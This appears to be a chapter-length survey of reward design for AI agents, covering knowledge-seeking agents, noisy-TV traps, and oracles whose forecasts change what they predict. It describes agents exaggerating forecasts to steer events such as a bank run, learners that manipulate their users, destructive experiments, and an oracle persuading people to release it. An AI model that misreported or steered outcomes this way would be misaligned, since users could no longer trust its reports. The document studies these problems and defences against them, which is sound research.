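*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed an agent of this kind as a halfway point between Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI. Its only goal is to explore its whole world, so it needs no teacher to give it rewards. Two versions became standard. The Shannon agent's utility is the surprisal, −ln ξ(e), and the Square agent's is the negative of the probability, −ξ(e). Both are entropy-seeking agents, since they look for observations they can't predict.

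Neither the Shannon agent nor the Square agent would stay in a familiar dark room or cover its camera, because each gets its lowest possible utility (0 for Shannon, −1 for Square) from an observation it was sure of. The Square agent's utility runs from −1 to 0, so if a missed step counts as 0, it does best by switching itself off. The Shannon agent has no reason to do this because its utility is never negative.

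Surprise is a good measure of learning in a deterministic world, where each environment allows exactly one observation after each action. Observation e rules out every environment that predicted something else and multiplies the weights of the rest by 1/ξ(e). The KL divergence between the agent's new beliefs and its old ones is therefore ln [1/ξ(e)], which is the surprisal, so the agent is surprised only when it learns something. Leike and Hutter cite proofs that in such worlds a Shannon agent's performance approaches the best possible by its own standard.

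Truly random events, such as the noisy television described earlier, can also surprise the agent even when it understands them perfectly. A screen of 100 random black or white pixels gives the Shannon agent a reward of 69.3 every frame while it is on, whereas opening a door to find which of two equally likely rooms is behind it gives a reward of 0.69, once. The agent therefore watches the screen instead of opening the door. If there is no screen, it can make its own noise by rolling dice or tuning a radio between stations.

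Leike and Hutter describe another failure, which occurs when the agent's probabilities don't add up to 1 because the world may end. Suppose an agent considers two environments equally likely and has two levers. Lever A works 10% of the time and shows a 0 in one environment and a 1 in the other. Lever B works 50% of the time and shows a 0 in both. If the lever it pulls doesn't work, the agent gets no more observations. Only lever A can reveal which environment the agent is in. But the Shannon agent counts uncertainty about whether the world will end as something to learn, so it values lever A at 0.432 bits and lever B at 0.5 bits. It therefore pulls lever B and learns nothing about its environment.

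Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 fixes this example, because lever A is then worth one bit and lever B is worth nothing. But rescaling amounts to assuming that the agent will survive, so the agent now pulls lever A even though this ends its world nine times in ten.

### Separating information from noise

A little algebra shows which part of the surprise is worth having. The agent expects a surprisal equal to the entropy of its mixture, and this has two parts:

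H(ξ) = Σ w(ν) H(ν) + Σ w(ν) KL(ν‖ξ)

This follows from writing the entropy as −Σ w(ν) Σ ν(e) ln ξ(e). The inner sum, with its minus sign, is the expected surprisal of forecasting with ξ when observations follow ν, which equals H(ν) + KL(ν‖ξ). Averaged over environments, the first term, Σ w(ν) H(ν), is noise, the uncertainty that would remain on average if the agent knew its environment. The second, Σ w(ν) KL(ν‖ξ), is the expected information gain.

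Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, defined an agent that pursues only the second part. For a single observation, its utility is the KL divergence of its new beliefs from its old ones:

information gain = Σ w(ν|e) ln [w(ν|e) / w(ν)]

where w(ν|e) is the probability of ν after observing e. Once the agent understands the static on a screen, all the environments it still considers possible give the static the same probabilities. Each ν is then equal to ξ as far as the screen is concerned, every KL(ν‖ξ) is zero, and the television is worth nothing. A dark room that the agent already knows is worth nothing either, and nor is a camera that the agent has rigged to show only zeros. Ring and Orseau had accordingly found in 2011 that a knowledge-seeker, unlike their prediction-seeker, has no use for a delusion box.

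The barometer example from the section on certainty shows how this reward relates to the log score. A reading moves the forecaster from 70% to either 90% or 50%, for information gains of 0.116 and 0.087. Their average, 0.102, is also the amount by which looking at the barometer raised the expected log score. The new reward measures this improvement and leaves out how uncertain the forecaster was to begin with.

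Suppose an agent has a coin that is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and can toss it as often as it likes. The table splits the agent's expected total surprisal into the two parts.

| Number of tosses | Total surprisal | Noise | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.07 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1.96 | 1.39 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 4.16 | 3.47 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 35.35 | 34.66 | 0.69 |

A surprise-seeker would hope for a fair coin and toss it forever. The information-seeker has almost everything it can get after ten tosses.

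Orseau and colleagues proved that their agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take. Leike and Hutter note that an ordinary Bayesian reward-seeker, by contrast, learns the value of its own policy but generally not what would have happened if it had acted differently.

### A limited supply

The coin could never have paid more than 0.693, which is the entropy of the agent's initial belief about it. The same limit holds in general. Let w₀(ν) be the prior probability of environment ν and w_t(ν) its probability after t steps. The expected information gain at each step is the average of ln [w_t(ν) / w_{t−1}(ν)] over all environments and over the observations each of them would produce. Added up over T steps, these logarithms cancel in pairs:

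ln (w₁/w₀) + ln (w₂/w₁) + … + ln (w_T/w_{T−1}) = ln w_T − ln w₀ ≤ −ln w₀

The inequality holds because w_T is a probability, so its logarithm can't be positive. Averaging over environments, weighted by their prior probabilities, gives

total expected information gain ≤ −Σ w₀(ν) ln w₀(ν)

The right-hand side is the entropy of the prior. An agent whose prior gives equal probability to a million environments can expect to gain at most 13.8 nats in total, however long it runs, while the surprise-seeking agent gets five times as much from one frame of static.

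Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, use this cancellation in a longer proof. The prior must have finite entropy, since otherwise the bound is vacuous. They consider infinitely many environments, so to keep the entropy finite they use a prior that shrinks slightly faster than the usual one as the length of an environment's shortest program increases.

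The bound applies to beliefs about which environment the agent is in, and that doesn't change. Some designs, including versions of active inference, also reward learning about the current state of the world, which the agent can keep changing so that there is more to learn. For example, it can shuffle a pack of cards, look at the top one, gain ln 52 (about 3.95 nats), and shuffle again. If the reward counts beliefs about the card, the pack is a noisy television, because the agent can keep collecting reward without learning anything about how the world works.

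### Knowledge-seekers in a maze

No computer could run the agents in these proofs exactly, so Leike and Hutter studied how closely a program could approximate them. They found that both entropy-seekers and information-seekers have limit-computable policies within any chosen margin of the best. A program can compute such a policy by revising its answer until it settles on the right one, although nobody can tell when it has settled. For exactly optimal policies they could prove only a weaker bound, which leaves open the possibility that no ordinary program can compute them even in this way. They expected that the bound couldn't be improved.

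Experiments therefore use much smaller sets of hypotheses. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) tests the three knowledge-seekers in a 10 × 10 maze. Each agent starts in the top left corner and can move one tile in any of four directions or stand still. It sees only which neighbouring tiles are walls and how much reward it has just received. One tile holds a dispenser, which gives a reward of 100 three-quarters of the time, and the agent can't tell it from an empty tile by looking. The agents planned six steps ahead, and the results are averages over 50 runs. Knowledge-seekers don't seek reward for its own sake, so the paper grades them on how much of the maze they explored.

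In the first set of runs, the agents knew the layout of the maze and had to discover only where the dispenser was. There were at most 100 possible locations, so they could learn no more than ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats. Once an agent found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn, and only the dispenser's irregular rewards remained unpredictable. The Shannon and Square agents stayed there. Each reward has an entropy of 0.56 nats, so in nine steps the Shannon agent could expect more surprisal than the total information it could gain about the maze. The information-seeker wandered off at random and explored slightly more of the maze.

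In the second set, every tile was a separate unknown that might be empty, a wall or a dispenser. All three agents explored more, but the information-seeker now explored far more than the others. In one run it found the dispenser early, ignored it and kept exploring. By step 440 it had discovered more than 90% of the maze, and it was still gaining information from tiles it had already visited, because each visit refined its estimate of how often that tile gave a reward.

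The software for these experiments comes from an earlier thesis, *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), which also includes a direct test of the noisy television. One tile produces random observations from a set so large that each is less probable than anything the agent expects to meet elsewhere. Both entropy-seekers got stuck on the noise and did not explore, while the information-seeker explored normally.

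The thesis also reports an odd result from a maze with a dispenser. The Shannon and Square agents, which seek surprise, received a much higher average reward than an agent that was trying to maximise reward. Presumably it helped that the noisiest tile was also the one that dispensed reward, but Aslanides had no good explanation for why the reward-seeker did so badly. An observer who saw only the rewards would have concluded that the surprise-seekers were trying to get them.

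Surprisal also caused a practical problem for Aslanides and colleagues, whose planning method requires the highest and lowest utility an agent can receive. Information gain lies between zero and the entropy of a uniform prior, but surprisal has no upper limit, so they had to choose one arbitrarily for the Shannon agent.

These mazes are tiny, and the researchers supplied hypotheses that were written for mazes and included the true one. The advantage of information over surprise depends on having the true hypothesis, because an agent can recognise static as static only if one of its hypotheses describes it correctly. Without one, it may keep revising its beliefs in front of the screen for a long time.

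### After the learning runs out

When an information-seeker has nothing left to learn, all its actions are worth the same. In the first set of maze runs, this produced a random walk. Such an agent is also indifferent between continuing and switching itself off, since both are worth zero.

Some tiny uncertainty usually remains, though. After ten tosses of the doubtful coin, the agent still expects to gain about 0.004 by tossing further, and if there is no penalty for tossing, it continues. An agent with many resources and few open questions would use those resources for ever finer measurements of things that nobody needs to know more precisely.

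A designer who wants forecasts as well as exploration might add the information gain to the log score with some weight β. Since the expected log score of the mixture is minus the noise minus the information gain, the expected total is

−noise + (β − 1) × information gain

With β = 1, the reward for learning only offsets the penalty for ignorance, so the agent's only incentive is to avoid noise. The agent seeks information only when β is above 1. With β = 3, the total is exactly twice Furutanpey and Dustdar's reward with the noise penalty λ set to 0.5. Like their agent, this one eventually looks for the least noisy place it can find, or stops if stopping scores zero.

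Cohen and colleagues' agent, Inq, mostly acts to collect an ordinary reward, but at each step it may start an "expedition", a plan to maximise information gain over a given number of steps. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to explore, up to a limit that is lower for longer expeditions. Because the total information available is finite, the probability of exploring falls to zero. As it does, the agent comes to know its environment well enough for its performance to approach the best possible from its current position.

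They also compared a simplified Inq with two older methods in mazes with a reward dispenser. BayesExp explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn enough, and Thompson sampling picks one hypothesis at random and acts for a while as if it were true. Inq did about as well as both in a 10 × 10 maze. In a 20 × 20 maze, it matched BayesExp, and both did better than Thompson sampling. If Inq's ordinary reward were the raw log score, it would learn its surroundings thoroughly and then settle in a dark room.

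### Experiments that cause damage

An information-seeker's utility doesn't include the side effects of its experiments. Suppose it thinks a bridge is equally likely to hold or collapse under a heavy lorry. Driving a lorry across is worth 0.693 nats to it whether the bridge holds or collapses. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that knowledge-seekers can concentrate entirely on exploring because they don't have to balance it against collecting reward. That helps them learn, but it also means their utility includes no penalty for destroying the bridge.

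The agent has a reason to protect its own ability to learn. Orseau and colleagues show that it avoids traps it can't escape, since they would cut it off from further information. This caution weakens as the agent has less left to learn. For example, an experiment might yield 0.69 units of information but prevent the agent from learning anything else. The agent refuses to run it while it can still learn 5 units by other means, but runs it when only 0.5 units are left.

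Agents that explore for the sake of reward have a more general problem. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a theorem about any agent whose performance is guaranteed to approach the best possible in every computable environment, as Inq's is if it doesn't look ever further ahead. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because it can never rule out that some neglected action has started to yield more reward. If no course of action in the real environment leads to near-perfect rewards forever, then for any event, it is certain that the event will eventually happen or that the agent will lose the ability to bring it about.

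If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitated. They say the result holds for all agents so far known to have this guarantee, even without the assumption about rewards. The event could equally be the collapse of the bridge. The guarantee doesn't prevent such outcomes, because it compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current situation. An agent that has destroyed itself and receives zero reward whatever it does is optimal by this standard.

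Inq explores to gain information but lacks the pure information-seeker's caution about traps. It values each expedition only by what it will learn within a fixed number of steps, so a trap at the end doesn't lower the expedition's value.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee can let the mentor pick its actions, and is more likely to do so the more information it expects to gain. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of handing over control falls to zero. In a simple test environment where some mistakes were permanent, Mentee did better than the agents with the stronger guarantee, and also better than its mentor, which the researchers had deliberately made weak. However, Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and there is no guarantee that it will ever find a course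 of action much better than the mentor's.

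## Predictions that change what they predict

A designer worried about levers, cameras and cloud-seeding aircraft could remove them all, so that the agent can only forecast. AI researchers call such a system an oracle. But an oracle can still affect outcomes through its forecasts, because people usually want forecasts in order to act on them. If a respected forecaster predicts high inflation, for example, shoppers may buy early and push prices up.

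Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, asked what such a forecaster would report. Let p be the probability it gives to a yes/no event, and let f(p) be the probability that the event has once the report is out. The agent then faces the problem

choose p to maximise S(p, f(p))

When the true probability f(p) depends on the reported probability p, a proper scoring rule no longer guarantees an honest report. In ordinary weather forecasting, f is constant. If f rises with p, forecasts are partly self-fulfilling, and if it falls, partly self-defeating. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the agent knows f but the person asking for the forecast doesn't.

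A report p is honest in this setting if the agent believes p after reporting it, so that p is a fixed point of f, meaning f(p) = p. If f is continuous, at least one fixed point exists, because the graph of f must touch the diagonal somewhere between 0 and 1. If changing the report always moves the probability by at most some fixed fraction (less than 1) of that change, there is exactly one.

### Several honest answers

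Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the strength of the forecast, so that

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The AI could publish 10%, 60% or 90%, and each forecast would be accurate once published. An honest forecaster expects a log score of −0.325 from publishing 10% or 90%, and −0.673 from publishing 60%. Among these three reports, it therefore prefers the two that make the outcome more predictable, and it is indifferent between making the bank fairly safe and making a run probable.

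The same preference holds for every symmetric strictly proper rule. Suppose p and p′ are both fixed points. Strict propriety gives

S(p′, p′) > S(p, p′)

because p is a false report when the true probability is p′. Now keep the report at p and let the true probability move from p to p′. The expected score changes along a straight line whose slope is S(p, 1) − S(p, 0), the difference between the score if the event happens and the score if it doesn't. If the slope is zero or positive and p′ is above p, then S(p, p′) ≥ S(p, p), and so S(p′, p′) > S(p, p). If it is zero or negative, the same holds for every p′ below p. So all the fixed points on at least one side of p score higher than p does.

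Under a symmetric rule, the slope is positive above 50% and negative below it, and fixed points at 10% and 90% have the same expected score. The agent therefore prefers whichever fixed point is furthest from 50%. An asymmetric rule can rank them differently. The rule with G(p) = p², from the two-headed coin example, gives the bank's three fixed points expected scores of 0.01, 0.36 and 0.81. An agent scored by this rule would most prefer the 90% forecast, which makes a bank run likely, and would choose the 60% forecast over the 10% one even though 60% is the least certain of the three.

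### Why one honest answer isn't enough

If a designer asks only questions with a single fixed point, the agent has only one honest answer to each, but a dishonest answer would usually score better.

Suppose a betting market sells tickets that pay $1 if some candidate wins an election. A trader who thinks the candidate has a 70% chance buys every ticket on offer for up to 70 cents, so she now wants the candidate to win. If other people see her purchases as good news for the candidate, and this makes a win more likely, she may buy one more ticket at 71 cents. She expects to lose slightly on that ticket, but buying it raises the expected value of the tickets she already owns.

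A forecaster rewarded by a proper scoring rule has a similar stake in the event, equal to S(p, 1) − S(p, 0), the slope from the proof above. Under the log score it is ln [p / (1 − p)], or 0.85 for a forecast of 70%. A small exaggeration of size d makes the event more likely by an amount proportional to d, which raises the expected score in proportion. The loss from misreporting is proportional only to d², because the expected score is flat at its peak. For a small enough exaggeration, the gain is larger than the loss.

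The tangent formula for S gives the size of the exaggeration. The agent's expected score is

S(p, f(p)) = G(p) + G′(p) [f(p) − p]

Setting the derivative to zero and rearranging gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p)

The left-hand side is the error in the published forecast. On the right, f′(p) is the forecaster's influence on the event, G′(p) is its stake in the event, and G″(p) measures how quickly the penalty for misreporting grows. The error is zero only if the forecaster has no influence at p or no stake in the event. Under a symmetric rule, the stake is zero at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for smooth scoring rules and smoothly varying random choices of f, the best report strictly between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being a fixed point.

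Take a forecaster with moderate influence:

f(p) = 0.7 + ¼ (p − 0.7)

Each increase of four percentage points in the forecast makes the event one point more likely. The only honest forecast is 70%, which makes the event's probability 70% too. The table shows the forecaster's expected log score for this and other forecasts.

| Report | Resulting probability | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | −0.611 |
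| 75% | 71.3% | −0.604 |
| 77.2% | 71.8% | −0.603 |
| 85% | 73.8% | −0.618 |

The best report is 77.2%, which overstates the resulting probability by 5.4 points. The agent gains only 0.008 by exaggerating, so even a mild reason to be honest might be enough to prevent it. But a pure score-maximiser would still exaggerate, and anyone relying on its forecasts would be wrong by 5.4 points each time.

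The newspaper's AI can also score better than it would with any of its three honest forecasts. Its best report under the log score is about 97.3%, which produces a 93.7% chance of a bank run and an expected score of −0.252. Its best low report is 5.5%, which produces an 8.6% chance of a run and an expected score of −0.301. The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% had equal expected scores, but readers respond more strongly to changes in the forecast around 90%. The AI therefore gains more by exaggerating there, and publishes a forecast that will probably cause a run.

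### How large the error can get

The formula for the error also limits its size. Under the log score, G′(p) / G″(p) is p(1 − p) ln [p / (1 − p)], whose absolute value never exceeds 0.224, so the error is at most 0.224 times the steepest slope of f. Under the Brier score, the ratio is (2p − 1) / 2, so the error is at most half the steepest slope.

When Oesterheld and colleagues simulated yes/no forecasts with a straight-line f, the worst errors reached these limits for slopes up to ½. At a slope of ¼, the worst error is 5.6 percentage points under the log score and 12.5 under the Brier score. At steeper slopes, the worst error shrinks because the event's probability follows the report so closely that an extreme forecast is nearly self-fulfilling. At a slope of 1, every forecast is a fixed point. But the forecaster's influence over the event keeps growing with the slope, so a small error doesn't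 mean the forecast did little harm.

The next table compares the two rules at a slope of ¼, for events with different honest answers.

| Honest answer | Best report, log score | Resulting probability | Best report, Brier score | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 77.2% | 71.8% | 80% | 72.5% |
| 80% | 87.1% | 81.8% | 95% | 83.8% |
| 90% | 94.8% | 91.2% | 100% | 92.5% |

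In the last row, the Brier-scored agent claims to be certain of an event that has a 7.5% chance of not happening. A wrong claim of certainty scores 0, but the agent's expected score is still 0.925, which is higher than the 0.91 it would expect from reporting honestly. The newspaper's AI would likewise report a 100% chance of a bank run under the Brier score, although the true chance would be 94.6%. Under the log score, a wrong claim of certainty scores minus infinity, so the agent never reports 100% unless doing so makes the event certain. The log score is also steep near 0 and 1, so each further step towards certainty risks a larger loss, which keeps the agent's reports away from 0% and 100%.

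The log score's advantage looks smaller when errors are measured in odds. A forecast of 94.8% implies odds of about 18 to 1, but the real odds in the last row are about 10 to 1. An insurer who priced a policy from that forecast would set aside too little for the unlikely outcome.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for yes/no questions, a scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes, provided the stakes can vary enormously with the forecast. They also prove that no scoring rule can do this for questions with three or more possible outcomes.

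They also simulated questions with five outcomes under the quadratic score. They generated 1,000 random linear versions of f and dropped 52 whose calculations took more than two minutes. Over the remaining 948, the average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. This is the straight-line distance between the two lists of five numbers, and moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another produces about the same distance. A quarter of the cases had errors above 0.138. The strength of the influence predicted the error only loosely (a correlation of 0.31), and the position of the fixed point mattered more. A random f is a stand-in for the way real readers respond to forecasts, so these averages indicate what is possible but don't measure how far off an actual oracle would be.

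### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, independently reached the main result for yes/no events, but counts a report as honest if it equals the event's probability before anyone published a forecast. In the first of Chan's two models, called drift, the event's probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. This is the straight-line f again, with the original probability as its fixed point, so the two measures of honesty agree. An original probability other than 0, 50% or 100% is never the best report under any strictly proper rule. The forecaster overstates probabilities above 50% and understates those below it.

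In the second model, reversion, a confident forecast makes the event less predictable. If a pundit announces that a candidate is sure to win, some of the candidate's supporters stay at home. A forecast of 0 or 100% moves the event's probability to 50%, and a forecast of 50% doesn't change it. Suppose the candidate starts with a 70% chance. A forecast of 67.5% would be accurate after publication, but a Brier-scored forecaster does best by reporting 64.8%, which leaves the candidate with a 68.3% chance. The forecaster understates its confidence because this keeps the probability further from 50%, which makes the result easier to predict.

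This forecaster's misreports are harder to correct for than consistent exaggeration, because whether it exaggerates or understates depends on how its audience reacts, which a reader may not know. Chan simulated three proper rules, and none kept the forecast closest to the original probability under both models. Even a possible fine for misreporting doesn't make exact honesty the best policy in these models, because a tiny misreport adds almost nothing to the expected fine.

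### Believing for gain

Philosophers have discussed a version of this problem for people's private beliefs. If the aim of belief is accuracy, and believing something can affect the facts, then a person might gain accuracy overall by believing something plainly false. Hilary Greaves, whom Oesterheld and colleagues cite, explored such cases in 2013.

In the best known example, Emily is walking in a garden and can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. Each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − x/2, where x is the probability Emily gives to there being a child in front of her. So each has a 50% chance of coming out if she is certain that the child is there, and all ten will come out if she is certain that there is no child there.

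Emily has eleven beliefs to score, one for each child. If she believes that the child in front of her exists, she gets a Brier score of 1 for that belief and expects 0.75 for each of the other ten, a total of 8.5. She gets her highest total, 10, by denying that the child she can see exists, because she then scores 0 for that belief but 1 for each of the others.

Under the log score, Emily would score minus infinity if she gave a probability of zero to the child in front of her, but she can still raise her expected score by understating that probability. Her best choice is about 6%, which improves her expected total from −6.93 to −4.16. Unlike the newspaper's AI, which had to compromise its only forecast, Emily gives up accuracy on one question to make ten others easy to predict. A forecaster that answers more questions at once may therefore gain more from a single false answer.

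Most people think Emily would be irrational to accept this bargain. Greaves compared several theories of how to choose beliefs for accuracy, including some modelled on causal decision theory, which evaluates an option by its effects. One version of the causal approach matched intuition in most of her cases, but no theory matched it in all of them. She concluded that there is a basic mismatch between the ordinary idea of rational belief and the idea of choosing beliefs for their results.

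Whether a trained system would make the same bargain as Emily matters more to a designer than the dispute over whether she is irrational, and it depends on the training method. Oesterheld and colleagues assume an agent that maximises S(p, f(p)) and so accounts for its report's influence on the outcome. A learner that treats outcomes as given and repeatedly adjusts its report to fit the latest ones tends, under suitable conditions, to settle at a fixed point instead.

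### Which learners exploit their own influence

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike ran early experiments on this question in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. For example, a system that predicts which articles people will click can become more accurate by predicting its readers better or by making them easier to predict.

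They built two deliberately simple tests. The first resembles Emily's bargain. A learner must predict two random numbers that each average zero, and it is penalised by the square of each error. The best honest prediction is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. A learner fails the test if it gives up accuracy on the first number to make the second easier to predict.

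In the second test, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating on the current step but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −½. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to care only about its immediate reward, so they expected it to defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up immediate reward to improve its future circumstances, the behaviour they wanted to rule out.

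Ordinary training passed both tests. Each update used only the current step's error or reward, so nothing favoured changing the next step. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. The scoring and rewards stayed the same, but with large populations and short intervals, the learners often failed the tests. A learner that had improved its own future data scored well at the next comparison, so the procedure copied it.

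Krueger and colleagues traced the failures to two causes. One is the longer time scale of the outer procedure. When they replaced population-based training with another outer method, the learners failed only if that method added up rewards over more than one step. The other cause is a correlation between a learner's present and past behaviour. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated a moment ago, so it is probably receiving the benefit now, and cooperation seems to increase reward even when a procedure checks only a single step.

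The second cause can operate without any outer procedure. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, failed the prisoner's dilemma test in 10 of 30 runs while maximising only immediate reward. Krueger and colleagues had started the learner with made-up data: a bad result from defecting and a previous move of "cooperate". Without this data, it always learned to defect.

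Their last experiment was a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. The recommender was a small neural network, and they compared 20 trials with population-based training to 20 without it. With the training, predictions became accurate sooner, while users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps.

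Krueger and colleagues had built these effects on readers into the simulation, so the experiment tested only whether the training method would increase them. The result also depended on the settings, and held when the user types began in roughly equal numbers and the mix of users changed faster than their interests. Swapping learners between copies of the environment, which had largely prevented failures in the two simple tests, didn't help here.

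At equal accuracy, population-based training changed readers more than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues take this as a sign that only fairly strong predictors can exploit their influence. But cause and effect are hard to separate here, because driving away all but the most predictable readers itself makes a recommender more accurate.

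## Scoring arrangements meant to stop predictors from steering events

The newspaper's AI and the news recommender can both raise their scores by influencing people, because their output changes the outcomes they are scored on. One way to prevent this is to score a forecaster only when nobody has read its forecast.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls such a system a counterfactual oracle. After the oracle answers a question, a random device determines what happens to the answer. Usually the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down before people read the answer. Occasionally there is an "erasure" instead, in which people never see the answer, and an automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule.

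Let ε be the probability of an erasure, and q_E the probability that the event happens if there is one. The oracle's problem is

choose p to maximise ε × S(p, q_E)

Nobody reads p when there is an erasure, so q_E doesn't depend on p. The factor ε shrinks every score equally. The oracle can't influence the outcome it is scored on, just as a weather forecaster can't influence the weather, so its best report is q_E. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst about its abilities, including that some answer would persuade its readers to release it. But the oracle gains nothing from giving that answer, because its reward is fixed at 0 whenever people read its answer.

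The drawback is that the oracle forecasts what would happen without its forecast. If the bank from the previous section has a 15% chance of a run when the newspaper prints nothing, the oracle reports 15%, but publishing that figure lowers the chance to 12.5%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed an experiment with a larger gap between published predictions and outcomes. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, which ranged from 0 to 25 when nobody saw the prediction. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted profit. If the network predicted 6 for a company heading for a profit of 6, the company would therefore make 7.8. The only accurate published prediction for that company would be 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on published ones, as the set-up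 guaranteed. For the most profitable company, a perfectly trained network would predict 25, and the actual profit would be 32.5 if that prediction were published.

This gap is sometimes desirable. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks an oracle about future dangers wants its predictions to be self-defeating. If a town reads a forecast of flooding and builds a barrier that prevents it, the forecast was useful even though it turned out to be wrong. The paper also describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the "planning world", the model the system uses to work out its answer. The operators then never have to withhold a real answer, but the model has to be right about what would happen without one.

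With real erasures, the oracle learns only from the answers that nobody can use. If one answer in a hundred is erased, a thousand training examples take a hundred thousand questions. The outcome also has to become known in those cases, so an oracle asked whether a treatment works will give a useful answer only if doctors still test the treatment after an erasure.

The arrangement also requires that people not react to an erasure. If the operators respond by putting the same question to a second oracle, the first may predict this and forecast a world in which people have read the second one's answer. Similarly, if readers take a blank space in the newspaper as a sign of trouble, q_E is the chance of a bank run among alarmed readers.

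The design also depends on the oracle being unable to influence the random device. Under the log score, the oracle's score is negative on average after an erasure and 0 otherwise, so it would prevent erasures if it could. Under the Brier score, which ranges from 0 to 1, it would try to cause them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke let the oracle choose part of its own question by having it name the most likely value of some quantity and give that value's probability. Under a symmetric rule, the oracle could get the top score by naming a value that is certain not to occur and giving it 0%. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require a rule whose expected score for an honest report, G(p), increases with the reported probability p, as G(p) = p² does.

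Their other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits the forecaster's influence but leaves its incentive to use that influence. People read every answer, but the oracle must choose from a short list of answers that they consider safe. It might name the share that will rise most in the coming week. This works if the best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it, so it fails when naming a share is enough to make it rise. Splitting a long answer between several oracles brings back the risk, because two oracles with 32 safe messages each can jointly send 1,024 combinations, some of which may be unsafe.

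### Training that ignores the effect of the forecast

Another approach leaves every forecast public and changes how the forecaster learns. Neural networks learn by small steps, each in the direction that would raise the score fastest, which is called the gradient. When a forecast affects its own outcome, the gradient has two terms:

dS/dp = ∂S/∂p + ∂S/∂q × f′(p)

The first term is the effect of changing the report while the outcome's probability stays the same. The second is the effect of shifting that probability. A stop-gradient makes the training program treat the second term as zero.

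In the earlier example, where each four-point change in the forecast moved the event's probability by one point, the only honest report was 70%. At 70% the first term is zero and the second is 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.21. Full training therefore raises the forecast towards the dishonest 77.2%, while training with a stop-gradient leaves it at 70%. With a strictly proper rule, the first term is zero only where p = f(p), so a learner trained with a stop-gradient can settle only at an honest forecast.

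Repeated retraining has the same fixed points. The designer fits a model to past outcomes, publishes its forecasts, collects the new outcomes and fits the model again. A forecast that this process leaves unchanged is called performatively stable.

A stable forecast can still be disastrous. If the newspaper's AI starts by forecasting a 50% chance of a bank run, the chance becomes 47.6%, so it reports 47.6% next, then 44.6%, and ends up at 10%. If it starts at 70%, the chance becomes 71.8%, and it ends up at 90%. The AI has no preference for either result, and a few weeks of nervous headlines at the start could determine whether the chance of a run settles at 10% or 90%.

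*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a case in which officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. Distancing prevents the cases, and without it they are certain. A forecast above 50% therefore makes the true probability 0, and any other forecast makes it 100%. No forecast can match the true probability that results, and repeated retraining makes the forecast swing between 0 and 100% forever.

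The stop-gradient also addresses only one way a system might learn to steer. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several others. A model may search through possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score. Selection between models may favour those that steer, as population-based training did in experiments by Krueger's group. A model trained entirely on historical data, which it could not influence, may also generalise unexpectedly once its forecasts can affect events.

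### A forecast for every decision

The officials can solve the Covid-19 problem by asking for two forecasts, one for each policy. The forecaster predicts many cases without distancing and few with it. The officials choose distancing, and the forecast for that policy comes true. Boeken and colleagues call the outcome "forecast-invariant" in such cases, because the forecast has no further effect once the action is fixed.

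Nobody can check a forecast about a decision that wasn't taken. Suppose a company can fund project A, which has a 50% chance of success, or project B, which has a 25% chance, and it funds whichever has the better forecast. An honest forecaster expects a log score of −0.693, from project A. If the forecaster says that A has only a 20% chance, the company funds B and never finds out that the forecast for A was false. The forecaster then expects −0.562 for its accurate forecast of B. The Brier score, written so that higher is better, has the same fault, with an expected score of 0.75 for honesty and 0.81 for the lie.

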